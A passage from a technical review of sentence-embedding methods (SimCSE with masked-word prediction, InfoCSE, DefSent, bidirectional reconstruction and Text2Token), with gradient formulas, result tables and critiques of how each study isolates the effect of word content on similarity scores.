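| 0.1 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| 1 | 85.1 | 85.8 |

The similarity score fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points, while the transfer average rose by at most 0.4. On the transfer tasks' test data, adding MLM with λ = 0.1 raised the average for all six models tested, by 0.35 to 2.06 points. Accuracy on individual tasks could still fall. For the BERT model trained on sentences paired with themselves, accuracy rose from 74.43% to 78.07% on paraphrases but fell from 89.80% to 87.01% on question types.

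These losses are small, and Gao and colleagues did not measure word content, so it is unclear whether the added task made words any more readable. It might not have, because the MLM gradient reaches the encoder's weights θ only through h_i, the final vector at each masked position i:

∂L_MLM/∂θ = Σ_i (∂L_MLM/∂h_i)(∂h_i/∂θ)

SimCSE takes its sentence embedding from the CLS token instead, so the task changes the weights that produce the embedding but doesn't directly train the embedding to record words.

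*InfoCSE* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) makes word prediction depend on the sentence embedding. BERT encodes the complete sentence as an embedding h, and a frozen six-layer network encodes a copy with some words masked. Two further layers predict the masked words from h and the frozen network's vectors. After training, only BERT is needed to produce embeddings.

The gradient now reaches BERT by a single route:

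∂L_aux/∂θ = (∂L_aux/∂h)(∂h/∂θ)

Suppose the sentence is "A man is playing a guitar" and "guitar" is masked. The frozen layers may narrow the word down to an instrument or a sport, but they are too weak to do much more. BERT receives the whole sentence, so the prediction improves if h records that the word was "guitar". Since the masks are random, h has to help predict any word that the context leaves uncertain.

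With the 12-layer version of BERT, InfoCSE raised SimCSE's average rank correlation on seven similarity datasets from 76.25 to 78.85. It also raised the transfer average from 85.81% to 86.63%, about the same as adding MLM directly, and the average search score on 14 datasets from 0.220 to 0.251.

Wu and colleagues argue that direct word prediction changes the encoder's weights too much and disturbs the contrastive task, while gradients that pass only through h have a smaller effect. Their tests on the STS Benchmark's development data support parts of this explanation:

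| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| InfoCSE | 85.49 |
| Six lower auxiliary layers not frozen | 84.41 |
| No preliminary training of the auxiliary network | 83.73 |
| No word prediction (SimCSE) | 82.45 |
| No contrastive loss | 40.00 |

Freezing the lower layers accounts for about one point. But by this stage those layers are separate from BERT's, so unfreezing them doesn't test whether word prediction disturbs the encoder. Unfreezing mainly strengthens the auxiliary network, which then depends less on h. The preliminary training accounts for 1.8 points, but some of that gain may come from training BERT itself for eight more passes through Wikipedia and a collection of books.

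The comparison with Gao and colleagues is also indirect. Their score of 86.2 is for SimCSE trained on entailment pairs, while InfoCSE starts from the version that pairs each sentence with itself. Wu and colleagues do not report how adding MLM directly would change that version's similarity scores.

A separate network does not entirely remove the conflict. InfoCSE's best result came with a weight of 0.00001 on the word-prediction loss. At 0.01, the score fell to 76.15, well below SimCSE without any word prediction. This may be because a heavier weight gives details of wording a larger share of the embedding, which corresponds to a higher ε in the formula above.

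### Entailment pairs and dictionary definitions

DefSent trains an encoder to predict a word from its dictionary definition. It embeds the definition and passes the embedding to BERT's word-prediction layer, which should then give a high probability to the defined word, such as "guitar" for "a stringed instrument played with the fingers". *Comparison and Combination of Sentence Embeddings Derived from Different Supervision Signals* (Tsukagoshi, Sasano and Takeda, 2022) examines how this training differs from Sentence-BERT's training on entailment pairs. Both encoders start from the same models and average their token vectors.

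Logistic regression could predict word content about as well from DefSent's embeddings as from BERT's before fine-tuning. Sentence-BERT did worse on the probes overall. It also did much worse than BERT at classifying questions and at telling opinion from fact. Tsukagoshi and colleagues infer that Sentence-BERT keeps less information about which words a sentence contains.

To see how shared words affect similarity, they sorted the pairs of the STS Benchmark by the Dice coefficient,

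Dice = 2 |W₁ ∩ W₂| / (|W₁| + |W₂|)

where W₁ and W₂ are the sets of words in the two sentences. They then split the pairs into five equal groups. Sentence-BERT ranked pairs with many shared words better, and DefSent ranked pairs with few shared words better. Three of their comparisons with "A man is playing a guitar" show the difference:

| Other sentence | Human rating | Sentence-BERT | DefSent |
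|---|---|---|---|
| A guy is playing an instrument. | 3.8 | 0.646 | 0.895 |
| A man is playing a guitar and singing. | 3.2 | 0.874 | 0.977 |
| The girl is playing the guitar. | 2.25 | 0.747 | 0.831 |

Sentence-BERT gives the sentence about an instrument the lowest cosine, although people rated it the closest. DefSent places it above the sentence about the girl, but below the one that repeats the anchor and adds "and singing". DefSent, the encoder with more readable words, is therefore better on pairs with little shared wording. If readable words simply made cosine follow wording, it should be worse on them. The training data are a more direct explanation. Sentence-BERT is trained on entailment datasets, which contain many sentences that look alike but differ in meaning, while DefSent is trained to match a definition to a word it usually doesn't contain.

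Tsukagoshi and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training in five ways. These are average rank correlations on seven similarity datasets, multiplied by 100:

| Training | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa base | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 73.19 | 74.31 | 74.10 | 77.99 |
| DefSent | 75.20 | 75.16 | 72.55 | 71.41 |
| Sentence-BERT, then DefSent | 78.45 | 79.06 | 79.19 | 76.61 |
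| DefSent, then Sentence-BERT | 72.89 | 75.24 | 74.58 | 78.18 |
| Both at once | 72.89 | 76.69 | 75.44 | 67.62 |
| Separate models, embeddings averaged | 77.81 | 78.63 | 76.36 | 79.53 |
| Separate models, embeddings joined | 76.03 | 77.25 | 74.90 | 78.73 |

When the two models kept separate weights, combining their embeddings beat both of them in all four cases. Training one model on both tasks at once was much less reliable, with scores ranging from 10.4 points below the better of the two single methods to 1.5 points above it. Training on the tasks one after the other gave the best result for three of the four models when definitions came last, but scores close to Sentence-BERT's when entailment came last. The entailment data are about 19 times as large as the dictionary data, so training on them last may have overwritten much of what the model had learned from the definitions.

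Separate models take twice as much computation, because each sentence has to pass through both. Averaging their embeddings keeps the original embedding size. On transfer tasks with BERT base, joining the embeddings scored highest, at 87.93%, compared with 86.49% for Sentence-BERT and 86.61% for DefSent, though its classifier received twice as many input numbers. The paper gives no word-content scores for the combined encoders.

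### Reconstruction in embedders built on language models

Recent methods often train an embedding to generate a related text instead of the original one. Su, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction*, added such a stage before contrastive training. The data consist of search queries q paired with relevant documents d. The model turns the query into an embedding e_q, then has to generate the document from it:

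L_q→d = −Σ_t log P(d_t | e_q, d_1, …, d_{t−1})

The model also has to generate the query from the document's embedding. Neither task requires an embedding to preserve every word of the text it encodes. An embedding of "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" should help generate a document that answers the question, so information about the pizza is more useful than the exact form of the query.

In five language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the extra stage raised the average score over 56 MTEB datasets by 1.12 to 1.35 points. Search scores rose by 1.73 to 2.54 points, while the change in STS ranged from −0.25 to +0.83. With the smallest model, generating in only one direction lowered STS from 81.27 to 81.04 or 80.70, depending on the direction, but using both directions raised it to 82.10.

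Su and colleagues checked whether longer training could explain the gain. On a smaller set of tasks, 3,000 steps of contrastive training alone scored 63.74, compared with 65.19 for 2,000 steps of reconstruction followed by 1,000 contrastive steps. Both runs had the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. But the reconstruction stage updated all the model's weights, while the contrastive stage trained only a small set of added ones, so the gain could still come from changing more of the model.

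*LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) adds special tokens after a query and trains them with two losses while keeping the language model frozen. One loss makes the tokens' final vectors match another encoder's embedding of the response. The other trains the same vectors to let the language model generate the response.

### Training an embedding to predict words

An embedding from a language model can also be compared directly with the model's vocabulary. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) multiplied text embeddings by the vectors of all the tokens and found that the highest scores went to key words of the text. An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Token*, turned this finding into a training method. With W as the model's output matrix and e as the embedding, the predicted distribution over tokens is

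Q = softmax(W e)

and training minimises KL(P ‖ Q), the mismatch with a target distribution P. In the first stage, P favours nouns, proper nouns and adjectives that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. In the second, it also favours related words that the language model itself associates with the text. For a description of a guitar-like instrument that sounds like a djembe, the trained embedding gives high scores to "instrument" and "string", which are in the text, and to "drums", which is not.

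An and colleagues compared this with an older method, EBAE, whose target gives equal probability to every token in the text. EBAE thus trains the embedding to record a bag of words. The comparison also includes LLM2Vec, which uses contrastive training without labelled pairs. The table shows Text2Token's best version for each language model:

| Model and training | STS | Search | All 41 datasets |
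|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, EBAE | 56.27 | 7.86 | 40.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, Text2Token | 72.86 | 41.57 | 55.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, LLM2Vec | 75.55 | 22.35 | 53.29 |
| Mistral 7B, EBAE | 62.35 | 9.40 | 42.16 |
| Mistral 7B, Text2Token | 73.93 | 38.12 | 55.10 |
| Mistral 7B, LLM2Vec | 78.24 | 31.05 | 53.94 |

Predicting all words equally gave poor embeddings, even for search. Predicting selected and related words gave much better ones, although contrastive training still scored higher on STS. This fits the idea that which words an embedding records matters more than how many. The model and set-up also mattered. When An and colleagues gave Llama two-way attention and averaged its token vectors, Text2Token's STS score fell from 72.86 to 52.99, below EBAE's. With Mistral, the same set-up still scored 71.89.

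Comparing EBAE with Text2Token comes closest to a direct test of whether storing word content in a sentence vector harms similarity scores, but the two also differ in how they weight words, which parts of speech they use and how they use related words, and the comparison has no word-content scores. SBERT-WK reports word-content scores before and after its method is applied, but all ten probing scores rose together, so the effect of word content can't be isolated. A cleaner experiment would train the same encoder on the same sentence pairs, add a word-content loss at several weights, and measure word content and similarity at each weight.
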